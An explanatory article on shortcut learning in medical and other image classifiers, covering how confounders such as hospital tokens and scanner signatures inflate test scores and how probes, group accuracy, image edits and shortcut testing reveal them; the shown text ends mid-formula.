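# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: why confounding features persist and what pre-processing cannot remove

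## What a shortcut is and why ordinary testing misses it

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, such as chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, or photographs of cats or dogs. Developers build one by fitting a neural network to images that people have already labelled, rather than by writing rules by hand. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Shortcut learning happens when the network gets the labels right by using something other than what the labels describe.

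The best-known medical case is a network trained to detect pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well such networks carry over from one hospital system to another. The network had learned to tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, recognising the hospital made the diagnosis much easier to predict. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used this case among others in the first general statement of the problem. It defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as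 real-world use.

The term's meaning has changed little since. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, describe shortcuts as correlations that are predictive in the training data but have no causal relation to the target task. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, add that such signals are unstable when the data change. Their examples include chest drains, which indicate a collapsed lung because a doctor has already diagnosed it and inserted the drain to treat it, and scanner identity, which predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly.

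### How training lets a shortcut in

The network takes an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a score, say between 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased. A loss function measures how far the score is from the label. An optimiser adjusts the weights many thousands of times to lower the average loss over all training images. The loss depends only on the score and the label, not on which part of the image the score is based on, so using any property that correlates with the label can lower the loss.

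In machine learning, a confounder usually means any property of an image or its origin that correlates with the label in the dataset but is not what the classifier should detect. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task and may stop predicting the label elsewhere. In the pneumonia case, the hospital is the confounder, and the metal token that identifies the hospital can serve as the shortcut.

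Statisticians use "confounder" more strictly, for a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, prefer to reserve the word for this sense. In their running example of waterbirds and landbirds, the bird's own characteristics are the confounder because they determine both its category and where it lives, while the watery background is the shortcut. The looser sense is still well established in medical imaging.

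*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, treats an attribute A as suspect if P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. A trained model may rely on only some of these suspect attributes.

### Two hospitals, 1,000 images

In an invented dataset of 1,000 images, half come from diseased patients. Hospital A supplied 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. The probability of disease is 0.5 overall, but 0.9 (450 out of 500) among images from hospital A. A rule based only on the hospital would label every image from A "diseased" and every image from B "healthy".

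| Group | Images in the dataset | Expected in a random test set of 200 | Hospital rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, hospital A | 450 | 90 | right |
| Diseased, hospital B | 50 | 10 | wrong |
| Healthy, hospital A | 50 | 10 | wrong |
| Healthy, hospital B | 450 | 90 | right |

The rule is right on 900 of the 1,000 images, so it is 90% accurate without using any signs of disease. If hospital A installs it and every patient comes from A, the rule will label them all diseased. If one in ten of those patients is ill, its accuracy will be 10%.

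A classifier may still rely on the hospital when the same images contain a real sign of disease. Suppose the sign gives the right answer 85% of the time at either hospital, and its errors are unrelated to the errors made by predicting from the hospital. On about 135 of the 1,000 images, the hospital gives the right answer and the sign gives the wrong one. On about 85, the reverse is true. Because the hospital is right more often when the two disagree, the most accurate yes-or-no rule based on these two cues uses the hospital alone.

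### What the random split preserves

Before using a classifier, developers usually test it by shuffling the images, training on most of them and keeping the rest, often a fifth or a tenth, as a test set. This guards against overfitting, where a network has memorised its training images and fails on new ones. Geirhos and colleagues note that the method assumes training and test images come from the same distribution, which the random shuffle ensures.

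That same shuffle also carries the confounder into the test set. A random fifth of the invented dataset contains the numbers in the table's third column, give or take a few images. On those images the hospital rule gets 180 of 200 right, so the test score is again 90%. The procedure is working correctly. It estimates performance on more images from the same mixture, and in that mixture the hospital does predict the label.

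Using a different measure does not help much. Medical papers often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine learning course, explains the AUC as the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under the hospital rule, a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.90. Among patients from hospital A alone, every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5.

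Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the same problem by training a small network to distinguish stars from moons in a toy dataset. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. A test set drawn in the same way cannot reveal which rule the network learned, because all three score well on it. The network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

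Real datasets yield gaps of similar size. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that a classifier of gastrointestinal images had an AUC of 0.994 under a random split and 0.723 when the same data were split so that image resolution differed between the training and test sets. The share of pathology it caught fell from 94.5% to 41.7%. *Fusing conveyor-belt images with existing in-line weight records*, a study of tobacco-leaf grading, reports 86.2% accuracy when training and test images came from the same days and 43.4% when the test images came from new days.

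A drop like this does not by itself prove that a model used a shortcut, because the new material may simply be harder. The tobacco researchers partly separated the two explanations. They set aside ten dates and trained on the other 24. A model developed with a random split scored 75.0% on its own test images and 37.9% on the ten dates. A model developed with whole dates held back scored 31.4% on those ten, which they judged statistically comparable to 37.9%. The date overlap had therefore inflated the first model's score on its own test images. Splitting by date gave a more accurate estimate of performance on new dates but did not produce a better classifier.

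Some fields have adopted stricter splits that solve only part of the problem. In pathology, a slide yields thousands of small tiles, and tiles from one patient must not appear in both the training and test sets. But splitting by patient can still leave patients from the same hospital in both sets. *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer*, a review, warns that scanners, staining and tissue processing leave site-specific signatures that can confound predictions, and calls for tests that leave out whole centres. Many of the studies it covers still rely on internal cross-validation or random splits. Beyond pathology, too, validation and test sets often share the training data's spurious correlations, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

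### When is it a shortcut?

Whether a mark in the images can serve as a shortcut depends on how it relates to the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) varied this relationship in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and laid a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. Networks trained on these pictures reached an average AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance, 0.86 on images with no watermarks, and 0.79 on images where half of each species carried one. The last figure is the lowest because the watermark makes the networks rank half the cats as more dog-like. It is still far above chance (0.5), so the networks relied only partly on the watermark and had also learned a good deal about cats and dogs.

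When half the dogs and half the cats carry the watermark from the start, it doesn't predict the class, so by the definition above it is not a confounder in that dataset, however visible it is. Networks trained on this version scored 0.89 on all three test sets. An ordinary random split would have produced scores of 0.92 for the network with the shortcut and 0.89 for the one without, so anyone choosing by that score would wrongly pick the network with the shortcut. Clark and colleagues add that a network may have good reason to use even an uninformative watermark, because where the mark covers part of the animal, detecting it helps the network subtract it.

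Some properties have a real connection to the condition. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, mention that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. A classifier without this information may diagnose less accurately, but one that relies on it too heavily will miss breast cancer in men or melanoma on dark skin. The correlation is the same in both cases, and no statistic computed from the dataset alone can determine whether a classifier is using it appropriately or relying on it too heavily.

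Calling a feature a "shortcut" is therefore a judgement about the intended task. If the task in Steinmann and colleagues' bird example were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. Researchers objected that the correlation does not generalise in 126 papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 104, that it does harm in 80, and that a human would not use it in 53 (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 papers appealed to causation. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no unified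 formal definition.

Bell and Wang also question the most popular criterion, generalisation, because no classifier generalises to every conceivable set of images and papers rarely specify which sets they mean. In the two-hospital example, if the classifier will only ever serve A and B, and the same kinds of patients keep going to each, the hospital remains a stable predictor that a physician might reasonably weigh too. If the purpose is to read disease from the image, or if a third hospital will use the classifier, the hospital is a shortcut. Developers therefore have to define the task and where the classifier will be used before they can interpret a test result.

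### Encoding, relying and the worst group

Encoding a confounder is different from relying on it. A classifier encodes a confounder if someone can predict it from the model's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and relies on the confounder if its decisions depend on it. Brown and colleagues found that networks that encode age about equally well can differ greatly in how much they rely on it. They studied networks that detect fluid around the lungs, and could predict a patient's age from each with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The networks' performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the training data had balanced ages across sick and healthy patients, and by 47% when the data tied age to the diagnosis. Knowing that age could be predicted from the features would not, alone, have shown which networks relied on it heavily.

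Sorting a classifier's errors by label and confounder can reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and confounder where it does worst. The hospital rule has an average accuracy of 90% but a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it fails on every diseased patient from B and every healthy patient from A.

Worst-group accuracy, as used here, goes back to Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds so that only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% in the worst group. When the task was to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark in photographs, with gender as the confounder, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On the training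 images, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate in every group. They had fitted the exceptions in the training data, but this did not help them classify new ones. Researchers still use the measure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it alongside average accuracy and uses it to select models.

It has two practical weaknesses. The rare groups are small, so in the random test set of 200, a single image changes the accuracy of a ten-image group by ten percentage points. It also requires a record of the confounder for each image, which doesn't exist for confounders that nobody has thought of.

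Investigators therefore start by listing candidate confounders, the properties that differ between the sources of their images, and checking which of these a classifier can detect from the pixels. They then test whether the trained classifier relies on any of them, since an encoded confounder may be harmless. If it does, they remove or balance that confounder, train again and compare performance. Next, they process the images by cropping, masking, normalising or filtering, and adjust the data or the training method to correct for whatever the processing has left behind. Finally, they test the classifier on images from a hospital or scanner that contributed no training images.

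## Checking which confounders can be read from the images

Hospitals record many candidate confounders with each image, such as the scanner, the date and the patient's age. The basic check is to list these variables, tabulate each one against the label, and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict each one from the images. The probe's input can be the image itself or the internal features of another network.

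Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, ran this check on 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. They listed five patient traits, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 details of hospital procedure, such as the scanner model, the technician and the priority of the order. Fifteen of the 19 variables were significantly associated with fracture. Probes predicted all 19 from the X-rays better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for order priority. The AUC for fracture was 0.78. The perfect score was for predicting the scanner model from the image, but Cajas and colleagues cite the study as evidence that scanner identity predicts fracture labels perfectly.

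### Tabulating each variable against the label

Tabulation requires no images or training. Many variables are easier to compare when each table is reduced to one number. A common choice is Cramér's V, which is 0 when the variable and the label are unrelated and 1 when their association is as strong as possible. For the two invented hospitals, with their 90/10 split, it is 0.8.

A low V does not rule a variable out as a confounder. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports a V between JPEG compression settings and object category of 0.047 in the smaller of two versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 0.067 in the larger. Networks trained on the larger version still encoded more information about compression and cameras, and this interfered more with their recognition of objects.

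The two versions differ in other ways too, so the researchers recompressed the smaller one to introduce correlations of chosen strength. With no correlation, a probe could barely predict the compression settings from a network's features. The stronger the correlation, the better the probe predicted the settings and the more compression interfered with the network. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell noticeably only when the correlation was strong.

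### Scoring the probe

A probe can score well without detecting any trace of the hospital. In the two-hospital dataset, a probe that recognised only the disease would be right 90% of the time if it predicted "A" for every diseased patient and "B" for every healthy one. *Data AUDIT* (2023) showed that a strong link between variable and label makes ordinary probe scores hard to interpret. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) deal with this by training a separate probe for each label, one for diseased patients and one for healthy ones. They advise against this where the image determines the label, as when a radiologist assigns the label by looking at the image. In that case, if the confounder also influences the label, sorting by label can create an association between image and confounder that does not otherwise exist.

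Among the diseased patients alone, a probe that always answered "A" would still be right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by taking the share of correct answers in each category and averaging over the categories. Always answering "A" gives 100% for A and 0% for B, so the balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. With K categories, guessing gives 1/K. Chance-corrected balanced accuracy rescales the result so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1:

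(balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With six sites, 1/K is about 0.167, so a probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 scores (0.500 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.40. With two sites, the same accuracy would score 0. A corrected score of 0.95 for six sites corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.96.

Drenkow and colleagues combined tabulating and probing on 25,331 skin-lesion images labeled malignant or benign. A variable's "utility" is how much knowing it reduces uncertainty about the label, and its "detectability" is how much the probe's prediction reduces uncertainty about the variable. A score of 0 on either measure means no information.

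| Variable | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers resized every image to 224×224 pixels before training the probes, but the probes could still recover the original height and width. The probes were retrained rather than frozen, which matters when judging pre-processing. The original size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no association with malignancy, so it is not a shortcut in this dataset.

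Drenkow and colleagues tested how much a variable with a utility as small as 0.05 could hurt a classifier's performance. They added an obvious artificial mark with a similar utility, trained a classifier, and reversed the mark's association with the label in the test images. The AUC dropped by about 0.2. This drop is close to a worst case because real variables are harder to detect than the mark.

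### Why a probe needs two controls

A pretrained network has already been trained on a large collection of images and is available for general use. Researchers often probe its features for confounders, but a successful probe does not by itself show that the network learned the confounder during training. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) tested this inference on brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE-I, a collection made for autism research.

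Rahbar compared three networks of identical design. One was trained on about 41,000 brain scans, one was trained on CT scans, and one was left untrained with random weights. Rahbar then trained a linear classifier on each network's features to predict which ABIDE-I site a scan came from, using 70% of the people for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. At the deepest layer, the chance-corrected scores were 0.95 for the brain-scan network, 0.93 for the CT network and 0.96 for the untrained one. No score for age, sex or autism diagnosis exceeded 0.41 at any layer. For six other sites, from ABIDE-II, the site scores were 0.87, 0.79 and 0.88 respectively. Untrained networks of two other designs also predicted the ABIDE-I sites well.

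Rahbar then left out the network and shrank each scan to 12×12×12 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), which left 1,728 numbers and very little anatomy. Using only these numbers, a probe scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex. The site signature, the combined traces of equipment, procedure and population that reveal where an image was made, was therefore already in the scans. The test used 331 people and a single split, but the choice of split can move a site score by 0.03 to 0.05, which is far too little to change this conclusion. Rahbar had not removed the skull from the scans or aligned the heads to a template, so differences in how each site framed the head may account for some of the signature.

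Anyone who probes a network's features should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input. The untrained copy shows whether training added to the signal, and the raw input shows whether the probe can find the signal without the network. The results affect the choice of remedy. If training had created the site signal, cleaner training data might remove it, but a signal present in every scan has to be removed deliberately.

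Trained networks sometimes outperform these controls. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), a pretrained network's features predicted kidney abnormalities better than an untrained network's in the middle and deeper layers, but not in the shallowest. Untrained layers can also lose information. When Rahbar used measurements of brain activity instead of anatomical scans, the site score fell from 0.81 on the raw data to 0.65 after one random layer and 0.36 after five. Rahbar concludes that researchers need to run the controls on each model rather than rely on results from another study.

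Sites also recruit different people, so a probe might be detecting differences between patients rather than between scanners. To check this, Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features and probed again. The site scores in the deep layers kept at least 95% of their value. The brain-scan network's score stayed at 0.94, the CT network's fell by 0.01 to 0.90, and the untrained network's fell by 0.05 to 0.93. Unrecorded differences, such as how much patients moved their heads, could still contribute. Scans of the same people at several sites would settle the question, but ABIDE has none.

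Another control checks the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes of language models on random labels, which the probes could learn only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, defines selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. Random labels can also reveal a faulty split of medical images. If each patient gets a random label and the probe still beats chance on the test set, it is probably recognising patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

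A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the probe's input may have lost a signal that the image contains. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) describes probes for faint patterns planted in chest X-rays. A probe given a 32×32-pixel window at the right spot detected a net-like pattern with an AUC of 1.000, while one given the whole image, shrunk to 64×64 pixels, did no better than chance. The summary features of large pretrained networks also lacked signals that were present in the pixels. A shrunken image can reveal a site signature spread over the whole scan, but it could easily lose a small metal token in the corner.

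### Variables nobody recorded

Some missing variables can be recovered from the image files, which often record the dimensions, date, compression settings and camera model. Others require looking at the pictures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical skin markings, chest drains and the letters that mark left and right on X-rays among the known confounders. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a way to automate the search. An AI reviewer receives rows of chest X-rays, highlighted where one learned feature responds most strongly, and scores that feature from 0 (core evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious). Its instructions mention tubes, pacemakers, burned-in text, image borders and patient positioning. People inspecting images can still miss confounders, since networks can predict a patient's race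 from medical images in which experts see no sign of it.

Developers can also start from the classifier's mistakes. Slice discovery groups similar images to find clusters with unusually many errors, and someone then looks for what the images in a cluster share. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) describes a test of this approach with planted biases, such as a link between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) cautions that a cluster of failures may not show whether one cue, several cues or a lack of real evidence caused them.

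Researchers can also test for a confounder without naming it, by training a classifier on parts of the image that contain nothing relevant. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes earlier experiments with 20×20-pixel patches of seemingly blank background. Networks trained on such patches from a set of face photographs identified the right person 87.8% of the time, against about 3.6% for guessing. For endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.75%, against 12.5% for guessing. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) reports 44% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, on lung CT scans in four diagnostic categories. The 25% baseline is right only if the test set is balanced across the categories.

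For images without a blank corner, Erukude and colleagues propose transforming the whole image, retraining the network and checking whether accuracy falls. They tried a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail at each position, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. After the wavelet transform, accuracy fell from 59% to 50% and from 85% to 72.8% on two collections of photographs from many sources. On three collections that they already considered biased, it went from 70% to 69% (CT scans), stayed at 100% (objects on a turntable) and rose from 70% to 80% (faces). The median filter showed a similar but smaller difference between the two groups. A Fourier transform lowered accuracy on every collection, so it could not distinguish the biased collections from the others.

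The researchers treat accuracy that holds steady or rises after a transform as a warning of bias, but the evidence for this rule is modest. It comes from six datasets, including one where accuracy had no room to improve and another with only 165 face photographs. Accuracy might also hold up simply because the images are easy to classify. The patch test is more direct when the background is really blank, and the researchers prefer it then. They also warn that a dataset can pass the transform test and still be biased.

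### Detectors trained for one suspect

An investigator who suspects a particular property can create training data for a probe by altering images. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, did this for sharpness and contrast, which vary with X-ray equipment and software. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and altered the sharpness of one half. Because all the X-rays were normal, a network trained to tell the halves apart could not use signs of disease and had to learn sharpness. They trained detectors for contrast in the same way.

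Before using the detectors, the researchers tested them on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period. A good detector should not be able to separate these two groups, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one group, the detector for that property separated the groups perfectly.

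On COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with 0.81. On three other collections, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same as on the Henry Ford images. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. These results are consistent with the COVIDx classifier relying on sharpness and contrast, but the positive and negative images in COVIDx may differ in other ways that it could also have used.

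### What a toolkit automates

ShortKit-ML, a toolkit by Cajas and colleagues, automates much of the statistical work. For each image, the user supplies a network's features, the label and the recorded attributes. The software offers 20 detection methods, including probes, clustering and comparisons of error rates between groups. It corrects for multiple testing, counts how many methods flag each attribute and produces a report. It also includes six mitigation methods and can repeat the checks after applying them.

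The number of methods that agree matters because individual methods can be very unreliable. On synthetic features with no shortcut, three of the 12 methods reported one every time. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated the false alarms, but that rule also missed the weakest planted signal.

On real chest X-ray features, the probes detected sex in most networks but never race, although other methods flagged it. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode race in a more diffuse form that probes miss, but their evidence is weak in places. In one of their two X-ray datasets, five methods flagged race for three of the four networks. Three of those methods always flag a shortcut, and a fourth did the same on shortcut-free data with 512 features per image, and these networks produce more features than that. This leaves only one clustering method as support in that dataset. The toolkit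 also cannot check an attribute that nobody has recorded.

### Encoded but not used

A readable confounder is an opportunity for a shortcut, not proof of one. Cajas and colleagues attach this caveat to their own tool's alarms.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. For one type of model, a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word representations the models started with. In a separate comparison using the full training set, starting that type of model with random word representations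 instead reduced the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%.

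## Testing whether a classifier relies on a confounder

To test whether a classifier relies on a confounder it encodes, investigators have to vary the confounder and check whether the classifier's decisions change. They can compare groups of existing images, edit one feature of an image while holding the rest fixed, or retrain the network so that it encodes the confounder more or less strongly.

### Accuracy by group

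Comparing groups is the easiest of these tests, since it needs only a test set and a record of the confounder. One way is to compute the AUC separately within each hospital, where recognising the hospital cannot help to rank the patients. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on test images from both systems together, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each. Ranking patients only by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital gave 0.861 on the combined images. The network's combined AUC exceeded both separate figures because it scored patients with the same diagnosis differently at the two hospitals.

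Gaps between groups can have other causes. Brown and colleagues point out that a disease may look different in different patients (hair loss follows one pattern in men and another in women), and that some groups may have less reliable labels or poorer data.

A cut-off between "healthy" and "diseased" chosen at one hospital can also mislead at another. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. One network caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the training hospital but 0.8% at Stanford, where its AUC for that condition was still above 0.82. The network could still rank the Stanford patients, but the cut-off chosen at the training hospital was far too high for them.

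The test also needs images in every group. If all the diseased patients came from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B, two of the four groups would be empty and there would be nothing to compare.

### COVID-19 detectors and the cues they used

Many developers of COVID-19 detectors had this problem early in the pandemic because they took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector to find out what it had learned. Their first dataset took its positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images from 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this arrangement lets a network learn to recognise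 datasets instead of disease.

The second dataset seemed less likely to be confounded because its positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain. The positives came from a collection of 1,596 X-rays from hospitals across the region, and the negatives from 96,270 X-rays made at one hospital there. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. The AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the training dataset and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Even the networks trained on the Spanish images lost roughly half of their margin over guessing.

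The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Images in publications tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish positives might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

The researchers first looked for the cues with heat maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the network's score. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows added for publication, the image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to redraw positive X-rays as negative and negative ones as positive. It changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed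 the markers and altered the borders.

Neither method could prove that the detector relied on a particular cue, so the researchers edited the images. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the detector's predicted odds for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly even. The predicted probability for the positive image fell from 99.995% to 98.8%, a large change in the odds but not enough to alter the diagnosis. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, and the predicted probability rose from 0.001% to 0.8%.

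Any pasted patch might change a network's output, so each edit needed a control. The researchers swapped or pasted 1,000 random patches of the same size and recorded the effect of each. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker, and only four had a larger effect than the shoulders. These results are good evidence that the detector relied on these cues in these images, but they do not show how much of its overall accuracy came from each cue.

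The researchers also warned that a classifier that relies on a shortcut can still pass a test at a new hospital if the same shortcut works there. Networks predicted a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back with AUCs of at least 0.949, both inside and outside the training dataset. The difference in patient positioning between positive and negative images also appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their detector's performance, less than the external AUCs alone would suggest.

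*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* supports this warning. A network trained with one set of COVID-19 sources had an AUC of 1.00 on those sources and 0.38 on unseen ones. When both classes came from the same hospital system, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. On one unseen American source, a network trained with Spanish positives was 88% accurate, compared with 68% for one trained with German positives. The Spanish and American images may share a confounder, or the Spanish images may have been better training data.

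DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such detectors was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Cutting and pasting works for a marker in a corner, but not for a feature that blends into the anatomy. For such features, *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator that takes an X-ray and a short text prompt, such as the name of a disease, and redraws the X-ray with that disease added. The confounder here is another disease. Sick patients often have several conditions at once, so a classifier trained to detect many of them may learn to raise its score for one whenever the X-ray shows another.

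Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and found about 93% of them realistic. The tool added six of the eight requested conditions in 89% to 99% of cases. It was less reliable for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers dropped those two.

They then took X-rays with no reported disease, added one condition at a time and compared the scores of four existing classifiers before and after. Because the classifiers use different scales, the researchers converted each score to a percentile among that classifier's scores for the whole collection. In all four, adding one disease shifted the predictions for others. Ark+, a large model trained on several collections, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

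Some of these increases may be correct. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to add only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those edited to add any other condition. When the classifier's score for an enlarged heart rises after such an edit, the generator may really have enlarged the heart. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may also leave traces that no radiologist can see. Passing an X-ray through the generator without adding a disease would be a useful control, comparable to DeGrave and colleagues' random patches.

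The edited images can also serve as training data. Cooke and colleagues trained a new classifier on 65,315 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with a public classifier of the same design trained only on real NIH images. On NIH test images, the new classifier had a higher AUC for all six conditions. For fluid in the lungs, the AUC was 0.901, compared with 0.766 for the public classifier. On PadChest, a Spanish collection not used to train the generator or the new classifier, the AUC was higher for five of the six conditions. The largest gain there was for hernia, from 0.784 to 0.898, while the AUC for lung mass fell from 0.841 to 0.833.

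Adding one disease now had much less effect on the predictions for the others, so the training changed the behaviour it targeted. It is less clear whether this change raised the AUCs, because the new classifier also trained on 136,000 extra images. Models trained on many more real collections still did better on PadChest. The new classifier also tended to underpredict other diseases when one was present. Each synthetic image had gained only one requested disease, so the classifier had learned to treat the presence of one disease as evidence against the rest.

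### Shortcut testing: turning the encoding up and down

A patient's age is hard to edit in an X-ray because its traces may be spread over the whole image, so Brown and colleagues changed the network instead. Their method, called shortcut testing, trains many versions of a classifier that encode an attribute more or less strongly, and checks whether fairness changes with the strength of the encoding. In the main experiment, the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the attribute was age. The procedure has five steps.

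1. Train the ordinary classifier, freeze its internal layers, and train a linear probe to predict age from the features. The probe's average error was about 11.9 years for the ordinary classifier, compared with 6.4 for a network trained directly on age and 13.6 for always guessing the average age.
2. Build a network with two outputs that share the same internal layers. One output predicts effusion and the other predicts age.
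3. During training, each output sends back a gradient, a set of numbers giving the direction in which to change the shared weights. Multiply the age gradient by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared layers.
4. Repeat the training with many factors. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five random starting points for each, which gave 125 networks.
5. For each network, repeat the age measurement from step 1, and also measure its performance on effusion and how much its errors vary with age. Then test whether the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

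Written as a formula, each update to the shared weights *w* is

*w* ← *w* − *η* (∇L_effusion + *λ* ∇L_age)

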